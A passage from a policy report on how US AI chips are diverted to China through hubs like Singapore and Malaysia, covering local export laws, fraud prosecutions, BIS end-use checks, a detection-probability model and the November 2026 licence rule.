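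The main shared control list for electronics is that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996. It covers computers above a certain speed on high-precision arithmetic, which might include some servers, but it has no equivalent of the American category for AI accelerators. Wassenaar's members include Russia and decide by consensus, so a new category aimed at China's computing power is unlikely to be adopted.

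### Singapore

Singapore's controls rest on the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that the country's control list matches Wassenaar's and those of three other groups, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology (Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025)). In his prepared answer, he gave the American chip rules as an example of unilateral controls, which he said Singapore did "not have legal obligations" to enforce (Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025)).

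Singapore requires a permit to export any listed item. Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* explains that the most sensitive listed items also need a permit when they only pass through, while others can change ships or planes without one if they leave the free trade zone within 45 days of arriving by sea, or 21 days by air. The Act defines transit narrowly, as cargo that leaves on the same ship or aircraft without being unloaded.

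Singapore does not require a strategic goods permit for an AI chip that is not on its control lists, even for an outright export, unless a "catch-all" rule applies. That rule covers unlisted goods only when the trader knows or has reason to suspect a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles that carry them. A trader who suspects only that a Chinese company will use the chips to train a chatbot does not have to apply for a permit. Officers can still ask for documents, and lying on a customs form is an offence.

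If Singapore listed the chips as controlled goods, its officers would ask to see an American export licence under Singapore's own law. Applicants for a permit have to attach a statement from the end user and, where it applies, either the supplying country's export licence or confirmation that the country places no limits on re-transfer.

### Malaysia's permit for American AI chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin would require a strategic trade permit, with immediate effect. The ministry relied on the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse it. The ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips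 to the national control list.

The rule covers the movement that matters most, a server leaving Malaysia, and it covers cargo that never enters the Malaysian market. A sale between two Malaysian companies, however, needs no permit. The catch-all section was also written with weapons of mass destruction in mind, so a defendant could dispute whether it applies to AI chips. The term "US origin" is ambiguous for an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan, but the ministry almost certainly meant American-designed chips, since the rule would otherwise miss most of the trade.

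Ten days before Malaysia announced its permit requirement, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The UAE finished its export control law under a similar threat in 2007 and stayed off the American list. Malaysia's permit delayed US restrictions by sixteen months at most, because BIS imposed a licence requirement in November 2026.

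It is hard to tell how well the permit has worked, because permit records would show the ministry only the shipments whose owners had applied. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

### Hong Kong, the UAE, Thailand and Taiwan

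Hong Kong's Strategic Commodities Regulations are stricter than Singapore's in one respect, because traders need a licence to import listed goods as well as to export them. But the list follows those of the multilateral export-control groups, and the government enforces UN sanctions, not those of individual countries. American law treats a chip that arrives in Hong Kong as having reached China. A Hong Kong officer who finds an H200 labelled as a computer part could act on the false label but not on the missing American licence.

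The UAE replaced its 2007 law with a decree-law in 2021, but its agreement with Washington has probably mattered more for AI chips. When the two governments announced an AI partnership in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. It wanted very large numbers of chips for its own data centres.

| Place | Are advanced AI chips on the national list? | Permit for transit and transshipment | Free zones | Another state's unilateral control |
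|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No category for them | Always for the most sensitive listed goods; for others, only after a time limit or if the trader suspects weapons use | Listed goods can wait there for 21 or 45 days | Not enforced, but lying to get around one can be a crime |
| Malaysia | Under review in July 2025; US chips need a permit under the catch-all | Yes, including for US AI chips | The permit rule still applies | Followed in part, through Malaysia's own permit |
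| Hong Kong | No category for them | Transshipment of listed goods; transit only for the most sensitive | The whole territory is a free port | Not enforced |
| UAE | No category in the multilateral lists it follows | Yes, for listed goods | The law applies there too | No general duty, but a promise to Washington to prevent diversion |

Thailand's 2019 law on trade related to weapons of mass destruction covers re-export, transit and transshipment, including in free zones. Like Singapore's catch-all, it is aimed at weapons and is hard to apply to a commercial data centre.

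Taiwan requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", and its restrictions on sensitive destinations extend to goods in transit and in free zones. Its list of these goods also follows the multilateral groups, which helps explain why the Keelung prosecutors charged forgery and breach of trust. But Taiwan sometimes adopts American concerns. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted parties, so exporters need a permit to sell them controlled goods.

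### The Aperia case

The Singapore fraud case began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, senior officers of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, who controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life.

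Charge sheets quoted in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* accuse the men of falsely promising that the servers would go only to the authorised recipients. The $390 million in Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) is the value of the transactions, so the suppliers may have lost no money.

Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026, and three months later they brought further charges and began prosecuting companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his firm would keep the servers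 and lease them out, and that he was only an employee.

Police also traced the money, and say Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million (about US$43 million) house, which he can't now sell. Wei pleaded not guilty in July (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). None of the charges is for smuggling, despite that headline.

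On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies linked to Shi had bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) describes the 41 charges both as money laundering and as consenting to fraud. Money laundering fits better because police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, and because the maximum sentence matches the ten years allowed under the money-laundering law. The case now covers five people and six companies.

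### Why the charge was fraud

American chip controls are not part of Singapore law, so prosecutors could not charge the defendants with breaking them, but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, described fraud as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not do (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). On that description, a buyer who pays the full price can still defraud a supplier that would have refused the sale. The fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

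Shanmugam also suggested at first that the traders had misled Singapore's agencies about the servers' final destination on customs documents. The fraud charges that police described in July 2026 are instead for allegedly misleading the suppliers. These charges may be easier to prove, because prosecutors do not have to show where the servers ended up. The servers went to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said of their later movements, "we have no visibility beyond our borders". If Aperia told the suppliers it would use the servers and then sold them to another company, the sale is evidence that it lied.

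Prosecutors can extend the method along the chain of resales by charging the next buyer with money laundering. Customs officers never see a sale between two local companies, but the sale leaves invoices and bank transfers.

Fraud law has a large gap, however, because it depends on somebody being deceived. American prosecutors allege that Super Micro's own managers helped to arrange the diversion through Company-1. If a buyer in Singapore told the truth to a sales manager who was part of the scheme, it would be much harder to say whom the buyer had defrauded. A trader who sent unlisted chips to China openly, with honest papers and no promise to the supplier, might commit no offence in Singapore.

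The charge also makes Singapore dependent on the supplier's records. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Super Micro had given Singapore's police only limited cooperation. Singapore first asked American officials for help with the company in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, with little result.

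The same statement describes how the Megaspeed inquiry stalled. Companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the servers had not entered the Singapore market. Police could not establish from declarations made in Singapore whether the servers had gone beyond Malaysia. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, but police learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers came to do their check. Police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport.

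In February 2026 police concluded that they lacked enough evidence against her over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. That was a mild outcome for misleading the police in a case of this size, although the ministry says it has handled others in the same way. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

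The ministry was defending itself when it published this account, days after Megaspeed became a scandal. The US Justice Department may have had a reason to hold back, since it was preparing a case against people at Super Micro that it unsealed in March 2026. Even so, a government that wants a hub to prosecute diverters has to give the hub evidence that only American companies hold.

### What the hubs stand to gain and lose

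Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament in the same February 2025 session that the country's trade is three times its gross domestic product. Jamus Lim, an opposition member, had asked whether helping transshipment was good or bad for the national interest. Balakrishnan did not answer directly, but said that two hundred countries could each issue their own export rules and that Singapore was not obliged to enforce them all.

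This is a reasonable principle for a port that handles everyone's cargo. A customs service that enforced American rules on chips could expect China to ask for the same help with its own controls on rare earths, and the two sets of rules might conflict. Balakrishnan also argued that a small country has to rely on multilateral rules and be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". The weakness of the argument is that few of the world's two hundred countries make chips that everyone else needs, so in practice a hub has to decide whether to enforce the rules of perhaps two or three governments.

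Checks also take time. Traders in Singapore have to apply for a strategic goods permit at least five working days before loading, and Malaysia's catch-all rule requires 30 days' notice. A five-day wait may not matter to a company building a data centre over two years, but a freight company moving a mixed load between two flights on the same night would lose its reason to stop at that hub and could use another airport instead.

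Data centres, by contrast, give hub governments a reason to check chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and they are worth little without American chips. A government that only passes chips on loses business when it checks them, but one that wants to keep chips for its own industry has more to fear from being cut off. This probably explains the UAE's promises and Malaysia's permit better than any change in their views on unilateral controls.

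Singapore is in the same position. Tan said that access to advanced computing was important for its national AI plans. But the AI Diffusion Rule put Singapore in its second tier, with around 150 other countries, and Washington did not say what a country had to do to reach the first. In the 1980s, a country outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls could at least hope for easier licensing. Singapore had little reason to accept the burden of new controls without knowing what it would get in return.

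So Singapore's government has asked companies to do much of the checking. In April 2025 the trade ministry and customs service told traders to take other countries' controls into account, screen their end users and watch for red flags such as odd shipping routes (Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025)). The advisory threatens action against firms that use fraud or dishonesty to evade controls they are subject to, but it creates no new permit.

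### Beijing's objections and Washington's

China regards the American controls as an abuse of national security and an attempt to apply US law outside the United States. In April 2025 its commerce ministry warned that it would take countermeasures if any country made a trade deal with the United States at China's expense. A month later, in a dispute over American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, the ministry said anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A Singapore bank or a Malaysian server company with offices in Shanghai could therefore face legal trouble in China for obeying an American rule.

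Malaysia's government came under this pressure after it signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. The agreement included a promise to align with American export controls, and China's commerce ministry objected to parts of the deal. A permit requirement under Malaysian law is easier to defend to China than open enforcement of a foreign rule, even if both would stop the same shipment.

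American officials and politicians answer that a hub can't stay neutral about goods it has no right to pass on. In January 2025, according to AsiaOne, members of Congress singled out Singapore and urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants other countries to adopt American technology for lawful business, but doesn't want buyers to get around existing limits through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster note that BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added the five countries.

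Washington has the stronger argument about results. Singapore's police started work in February 2025, and 21 months later they still could not say publicly where Megaspeed's servers had gone. But until November 2026 the United States required no licence for most chip sales to Singapore and Malaysia, so it was asking the hubs to police re-exports after choosing not to check most of the original sales.

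### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

None of the Southeast Asian governments publicly refused to cooperate with the new licence requirement. Singapore said it was studying the details and talking to affected companies. In a joint statement quoted in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), two ministries repeated that they do not condone companies using their link with Singapore to break other countries' export controls. They also said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies.

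Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, used the same phrase in San Francisco the next day and said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

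Singapore's diplomats can negotiate over the exception for American companies. Garekar points out that it lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google bring in chips for their data centres without a licence, while local operators need one. American cloud companies already accounted for most of Singapore's demand for advanced chips in 2025, according to Tan, so the total supply may not fall much. Local companies, including honest ones, will bear most of the loss.

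Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was the most accommodating. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she told CNBC, and promised to scrutinise companies more closely, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there in an inquiry requested by the FBI. According to Ang, they found server racks without their GPUs.

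Malaysia said that data centres would have to comply with the American rules, which goes further than Singapore's statement that companies should take such rules into account. Malaysia did not say that its own officers would enforce them. Within three days of the announcement, there were calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies facing the licensing process (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026).

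Hubs also face risks if they do too little. In its notice, the Commerce Department says the United States will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and could impose wider trade or import restrictions on them, according to Garekar. For an economy like Singapore's, those restrictions could affect far more than the chip trade.

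## Do the features that make hubs efficient defeat end-use checks?

When a hub's own officers don't enforce American rules, BIS has to check buyers itself, usually by sending someone to inspect the goods. Some of these visits fail because of the way hubs work, and others because of resale, fraud or a lack of staff, which can defeat a check in any country.

### How BIS checks a buyer abroad

BIS calls an end-use check a pre-licence check if it comes before a licence decision, and a post-shipment verification if it comes after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) sets out the steps:

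1. **Targeting.** A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and asks a supervisor to approve a check.
2. **Scheduling.** The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the US embassy helps to arrange the visit.
3. **Inspection.** An officer visits the buyer, looks at the goods and writes a trip report.
4. **Rating.** The supervisor rates the check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish, for example because the company refused access or had no office at its address.
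5. **Follow-up.** An unfavourable rating should lead to a preliminary investigation. Buyers with either bad rating should go on a watch list, so that licensing officers look harder at their next application.

Very few people do this work. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. A congressional amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) also gives a figure of 11 officers for 2025 and says that dozens of countries had none.

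The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers did about 88% of them. If there were still 11 officers, each averaged nearly three checks a week, often in several countries. Staff who promote American exports do some of the other checks. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in a review of firearms exports that these staff had no guidance on keeping the checks separate from their promotion work.

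Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before a licence decision. Most AI chip sales to Southeast Asian hubs did not need a licence at the time, so there was usually no application to prompt such a check.

Peters (2026), the head of BIS's enforcement arm, said in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that it had $87 million in fiscal 2025. That would have bought about 275 AI servers at the price reported in the Keelung case. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) put the 2026 figure at $122 million and asked Congress for $301 million for 2027, which would increase enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

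The workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security's agents appears heavy. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent, though an agency that wants more money has a reason to stress how overworked it is. But GAO found that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

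The inspector general's auditors also found that BIS chose its targets haphazardly. They interviewed the eight specialists who selected checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most did not mention using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one didn't know them. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, a task a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

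The auditors criticised BIS for checking less than 1% of exports. BIS replied, reasonably, that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. It pointed instead to its 676 Russia-related checks, almost 20% of which had bad results. But 94 of those 132 bad results were "unverified", so officers found signs of a violation in only 38 cases, or about 6% of the checks. Neither percentage measures how much diversion the checks missed.

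### Which checks do a hub's features weaken?

A seller or an official can check the papers, customs officers can examine the cargo, and an inspector can visit the site. The table shows which of these checks each hub feature weakens most and how well the chip cases support each link. Many of the cases have not yet been proven in court.

| Hub feature | Check it weakens most | Evidence from chip cases | Does it also occur outside hubs? |
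|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting cargoes | Customs | Moderate: small lots appear in shipping records, but the largest buyers ordered in bulk | Yes |
| Storage | Site inspection | Fairly strong: boxed or warehoused servers hindered checks in the two largest cases | Yes, but it needs more explaining |
| Resale | Papers | Strong: the Singapore fraud case rests on it | Yes |
| Specialised middlemen | Papers | Moderate: freight forwarders and traders appear in several cases | Yes, but hubs have more of them |
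| Light formalities | Customs | Weak: local law often gave officers no reason to stop the chips | In some places |
| Divided jurisdiction | Site inspection and any later investigation | Strong: Singapore's police lost the trail at the border | Yes, whenever goods cross borders |

Splitting an order helps a diverter most when the seller checks only large ones. In the Keelung case, staff had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. A buyer who wanted 130 could have placed 17 smaller orders through different companies, if each company could get onto Nvidia's list of approved customers. The defendants allegedly ordered 64 at a time and lied about the inspection instead, so splitting may not have been worth the trouble.

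Storage weakens a site inspection because an inspector cannot switch on a boxed server. Data centres often wait months for electricity, so a company can easily explain a warehouse full of new servers. Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect boxed servers, and Company-1 allegedly kept its replicas in a rented warehouse. Hubs have plenty of warehouses that ship boxes every day. But the workers in the Houston case allegedly relabelled their chips in New Jersey, so diverters can also find suitable buildings outside hubs.

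Resale makes end-user statements out of date. Super Micro could learn nothing about the next owner from a statement that Aperia would be the end user, and customs records cannot correct that statement if the next owner is in the same country.

Specialised middlemen make BIS's red flags less informative in a hub, because indirect routes, payments from third countries and undisclosed customers are common in lawful trade there.

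Suppose ten of every 1,000 shipments are on their way to a forbidden buyer, and all ten are paid for from a third country. If 5% of the honest shipments are also paid for that way, investigators have to look into about 60 shipments to find the ten. If 40% are, as might happen in a busy hub, they have to look into about 406. Checking for third-country payment catches all ten in both places, but following up takes nearly seven times as much work in the hub.

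The case against light customs formalities is weaker than it seems. Singapore's port handled the equivalent of nearly 45 million standard containers in 2025, so opening 1% of them would mean inspecting more than 1,200 a day. Servers often travel by air, but an airport that relies on fast connections has the same problem. More inspections would also have helped mainly by exposing false descriptions, since Singapore's officers usually had no other ground to hold a shipment of H200s.

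Divided jurisdiction affects every kind of check. A BIS officer in Singapore needs Singapore's consent to visit a buyer there, and Malaysia's consent to follow the goods across the border. Singapore's police faced the same obstacle in the Megaspeed inquiry. Arranging a visit through a foreign government also gives the company notice, which an owner could use to prepare replicas.

### How much can a sample of servers reveal?

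An inspector at a large site will rarely have time to examine every machine. Suppose an owner should have 2,107 servers, the number auditors recorded at Company-1, but 10% are missing. If the inspector asks to see 20 servers, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one will be missing is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Now suppose the owner has a convincing substitute for nine in ten of the missing servers. Only 1% of the serial numbers will then expose a gap, and the chance of finding one falls to about 18%. The general formula is

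P = 1 − (1 − m(1 − s))ⁿ.

P is the chance of finding at least one gap, m is the share of servers that are missing, s is the share of missing servers with a convincing substitute, and n is the number checked. In the example with substitutes, m is 0.1, s is 0.9 and n is 20, so P is 1 − 0.99²⁰.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The inspector has a complete list of the servers that should be there and picks from it at random.
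- The owner cannot predict the choice or move servers around during the visit.
- The inspector always notices an absent server but never recognises a substitute.
- The site has far more servers than the inspector checks. An exact calculation for 2,107 servers gives almost the same results.

In practice, obtaining the list may be the hardest part. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show cumulative shipments, and that its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. An inspector without a list might pick 20 servers from those on the racks, and that sample would miss any servers diverted to Shenzhen.

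A larger sample can make up for some of the substitutes. The inspector would have to check about 210 servers to get back to an 88% chance of detection. But if every missing server has a substitute, an inspector who looks only at labels will find nothing, even by checking every server. Switching on the 20 servers in the original sample would be better than checking more labels, because it would expose replicas that don't work.

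The alleged conduct at Company-1 comes close to this. If every real server had been removed and 99% replaced with replicas, a check of 20 labels would again have had only an 18% chance of exposing the scheme. The owner's preparation would have mattered far more than which country the warehouse was in.

Sampling also works only at sites that officers visit. If they visit one site in twenty each year, chosen at random, the annual chance of finding the gap is 4.4% without substitutes and 0.9% with them. Good intelligence would raise these chances considerably for the sites that matter.

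### When does diversion pay?

The model that Fisman and colleagues built for tariff evasion can be adapted to chips. The gain from evading a tariff was the duty saved, while the gain from diverting a server is the premium, the difference between its price in China and its price elsewhere. Diversion pays when

premium > handling cost + chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Handling includes freight, repacking, false papers and the middlemen's fees. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $1 million in China, a premium of about $450,000 over the American list price of around $550,000.

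BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a $550,000 server, the maximum is $1.1 million. If handling costs $50,000, which is only a guess, diversion is profitable as long as the chance of the full penalty is below 36%.

The answer depends heavily on the prices used. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives a higher Chinese price and an American price of only about $400,000. Both outlets say the Chinese price was previously around 4 million yuan (about $570,000). The table keeps the handling cost at $50,000 and uses the price outside China as the transaction value.

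| Price in China | Price outside China | Premium | Maximum civil penalty | Diversion pays if the chance of a penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $570,000, late 2025 | $550,000 | $20,000 | $1.1 million | It does not pay |
| $570,000, late 2025 | $400,000 | $170,000 | $800,000 | 15% |
| $1 million, April 2026 | $550,000 | $450,000 | $1.1 million | 36% |
| $1.1 million, in TechSpot's report | $400,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 | 81% |

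The first row is hard to reconcile with the diversion alleged in 2025. Diverters probably paid less than the list price, as the buyers in the Keelung case may have.

At the April prices, a 4.4% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of about $48,000, far less than the premium. The real deterrent may be stronger because this calculation leaves out prison and the loss of seized goods, or weaker because a front company with no money will not pay the $1.1 million penalty. If BIS could collect only $100,000, diversion would be profitable even if detection were certain.

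A hub's cheap handling matters very little to diverters. If handling cost $200,000 instead of $50,000, diversion at April's prices would still be profitable if the chance of a penalty were no higher than 23%. Cheap freight was important to a merchant shipping pepper, but a diverter can afford to send a server almost anywhere. Hubs are more useful to diverters if they make detection less likely or put the people responsible beyond the reach of enforcement.

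Better enforcement can also raise the premium. Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported in April 2026 that a crackdown on smuggling had dried up supply and, along with strong demand, nearly doubled the price of B300 servers in China. The higher price suggests that the crackdown was working, but it also increased the reward for anyone who could still deliver. By contrast, China's tariffs did not rise when customs officers caught more evaders, so Fisman and colleagues could treat the gain from evasion as fixed.

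### How do chips differ from earlier cargoes?

AI chips should be much easier to track than most goods that passed through the old entrepôts, because a server stays in use for years and an inspector can return to check whether it is still there. The lard in the Kim case, by contrast, could not be inspected after it was eaten.

Every server also has a serial number, which identifies it far better than the marks on the Springbok's bales identified them, but a smuggler can move the label to another machine. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report an allegation that the Super Micro defendants used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then put them on dummies. Advanced chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, which is much harder to transfer, but an inspector can use it only when the chip has power.

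The chips come from very few suppliers, and Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. An investigator can therefore start from a few sales ledgers, which helps greatly if the suppliers are honest and careful. But if their own employees help the diverter, as prosecutors allege in both Super Micro cases, false information enters the records at the source.

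Known diversion also involves a few large buyers. Company-1 and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list of allegations, so an inspector who visited the biggest buyers in each hub could cover far more chips than one who opened boxes at random at the airport. However, investigators may find large schemes more easily.

Unlike a barrel of lard in a warehouse, an AI chip also needs electricity and cooling. Expensive servers left in boxes quickly lose value as newer chips come out, so a long delay in installing them is suspicious. The power requirement does not hinder diversion once the chips are in China, where buyers have their own data centres.

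Refusing to maintain diverted systems gives the supplier only limited control. Nvidia told CRN that it provides no service or support for such systems (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). But Lee and Li report in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* that Chinese sellers were openly offering testing and after-sales support in 2025.

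The chips rarely need replacing either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 2,107 servers with eight chips each would need about 76 new chips a year. A buyer could cover that by keeping ten spare servers for parts.

Finally, officials know roughly where to look. The 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 averaged about 25 per country, so BIS could run many more in the five countries it singled out in November 2026 by moving officers from quieter posts. When goods stop in a hub, the warehouses, banks and freight companies involved can also provide records.

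A hub could therefore be a good place to check chips, at least until diverters move elsewhere, as smugglers seem to have done when Dubai tightened its controls.

### How much of the problem is due to hubs?

Some of BIS's failures had nothing to do with the places it was checking. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open for months or years. It never carried out 23 of those, which covered goods worth $1.75 million, and did not close the other 76 on time.

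The warehouses and traders that make Hong Kong a hub did not cause these lapses. BIS's managers learned of them from the auditors. The case-management system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check individually. The auditors' earlier review described an officer who found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong and recommended putting it on BIS's Unverified List, a public list of buyers whose legitimacy officials could not confirm. Although the visit had worked, nobody at BIS nominated the company for the list, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

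More money would ease the shortage of officers and might pay for better software, but it would do less to stop fraud inside a supplier. A false report from Nvidia's Taiwan office could have concealed a buyer in any country to which exports needed no licence. Resale is also a general problem, as the loss of two VAX computers in West Germany showed.

Two difficulties are more specific to hubs. Legitimate trade there produces many of the same warning signs as diversion, so each sign is less useful. Goods also move on quickly to another country, which spreads the evidence across several jurisdictions. The second difficulty is better supported, because Singapore's government has described how its own inquiry stalled. The first follows from how hubs trade, but the chip cases do not show how many false alarms investigators face.

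BIS's published figures don't show how large the hub effect is. Its annual report gives one worldwide total for end-use checks, without results by country. Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret, because BIS picks buyers it already suspects. A fairer test would be for inspectors to visit randomly chosen large buyers in Malaysia and Singapore and similar buyers in, say, Germany and Japan, and compare the share of chips they could not find.

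Company-1's alleged methods would probably have worked in Osaka too, although it might have been harder to explain why a Japanese data-centre company was sending thousands of unmarked boxes abroad.

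## Which remedies are available, and what did similar ones achieve before?

A government can try to stop diversion by vetting buyers before a sale or tracking the chips afterwards. Until November 2026 the United States did little of either in Southeast Asia, because most sales there needed no licence and BIS had only about a dozen officers abroad. It has since required licences for sales to several hubs, and Congress may soon order chip tracking. Governments tried most of these remedies in some form against earlier entrepôts, though rarely in exactly the same form.

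### Licences for five countries

On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also covers sales within those countries, so a data centre in Johor needs American permission to sell its servers to another company there. BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The rule uses the term "SI semiconductors" for these ordinary AI accelerators. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which a presidential order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".

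The licence requirement lets officials intervene before the chips are shipped, which they rarely did when most sales to the hubs needed no application. BIS can now visit a data centre before its servers arrive, and refuse a doubtful buyer without proving where the chips would have gone. The process also delays honest buyers. Officials will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), and BIS has been short of the staff needed to do this.

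Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as the seller reports the transaction. The exemption covers the American cloud companies that account for most of Singapore's demand, but smugglers could also exploit it. The alleged schemes in Los Angeles, Tampa and Houston all involved small American companies. ALX Solutions would not have qualified by shipping to freight forwarders in Singapore, but its owners could have opened a Malaysian branch and named it as the end user. Whether that would have worked depends on how closely BIS reads the sellers' reports.

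Under the rule, BIS can act against governments too. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The nearest precedent is BIS's 2007 proposal to list "Destinations of Diversion Concern", which very probably led the UAE to pass its export law sooner. The UAE could still stay off that list by acting, whereas exports to the five countries already need licences, and their governments can only hope to have the requirement lifted. The UAE was also slow to enforce its law regularly, which shows the limits of such a threat.

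### Will the trade move elsewhere?

Some of the diversion will probably move to countries outside the five. Smugglers seem to have moved from Dubai to Malaysia when Dubai tightened its controls. The last Keelung servers were bound for Japan, and C4ADS found some of its 50 shipments in India, and neither country is among the five.

Large orders are harder to move to another country than small ones, because the manufacturer has to believe that the buyer's data centre is real. A new company could hardly justify buying $2.5 billion worth of servers for a country with little electricity to spare. Diverters who need that many servers are therefore more likely to try Japan or India than a small port with few data centres. They might also stay in Malaysia and apply for licences with false papers.

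If the trade moves to other countries, the rule lets the commerce secretary add them after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. But the process can be slow. The restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand took 16 months to go from a reported draft to a rule, while $510 million worth of Company-1's servers allegedly reached China within a few weeks.

Trade figures could give an early warning. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov detected re-exports to Russia by comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned goods sold to its neighbours. Officials could likewise compare sales of AI servers and ordinary servers to countries outside the rule. If sales of AI servers to one of these countries jumped after November 2026 and sales of ordinary servers did not, BIS would have a reason to look there, although a real data-centre boom would produce the same pattern.

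### Computing for rent

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them, by renting the chips and sending its data there over the internet. For years the EAR did not cover this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

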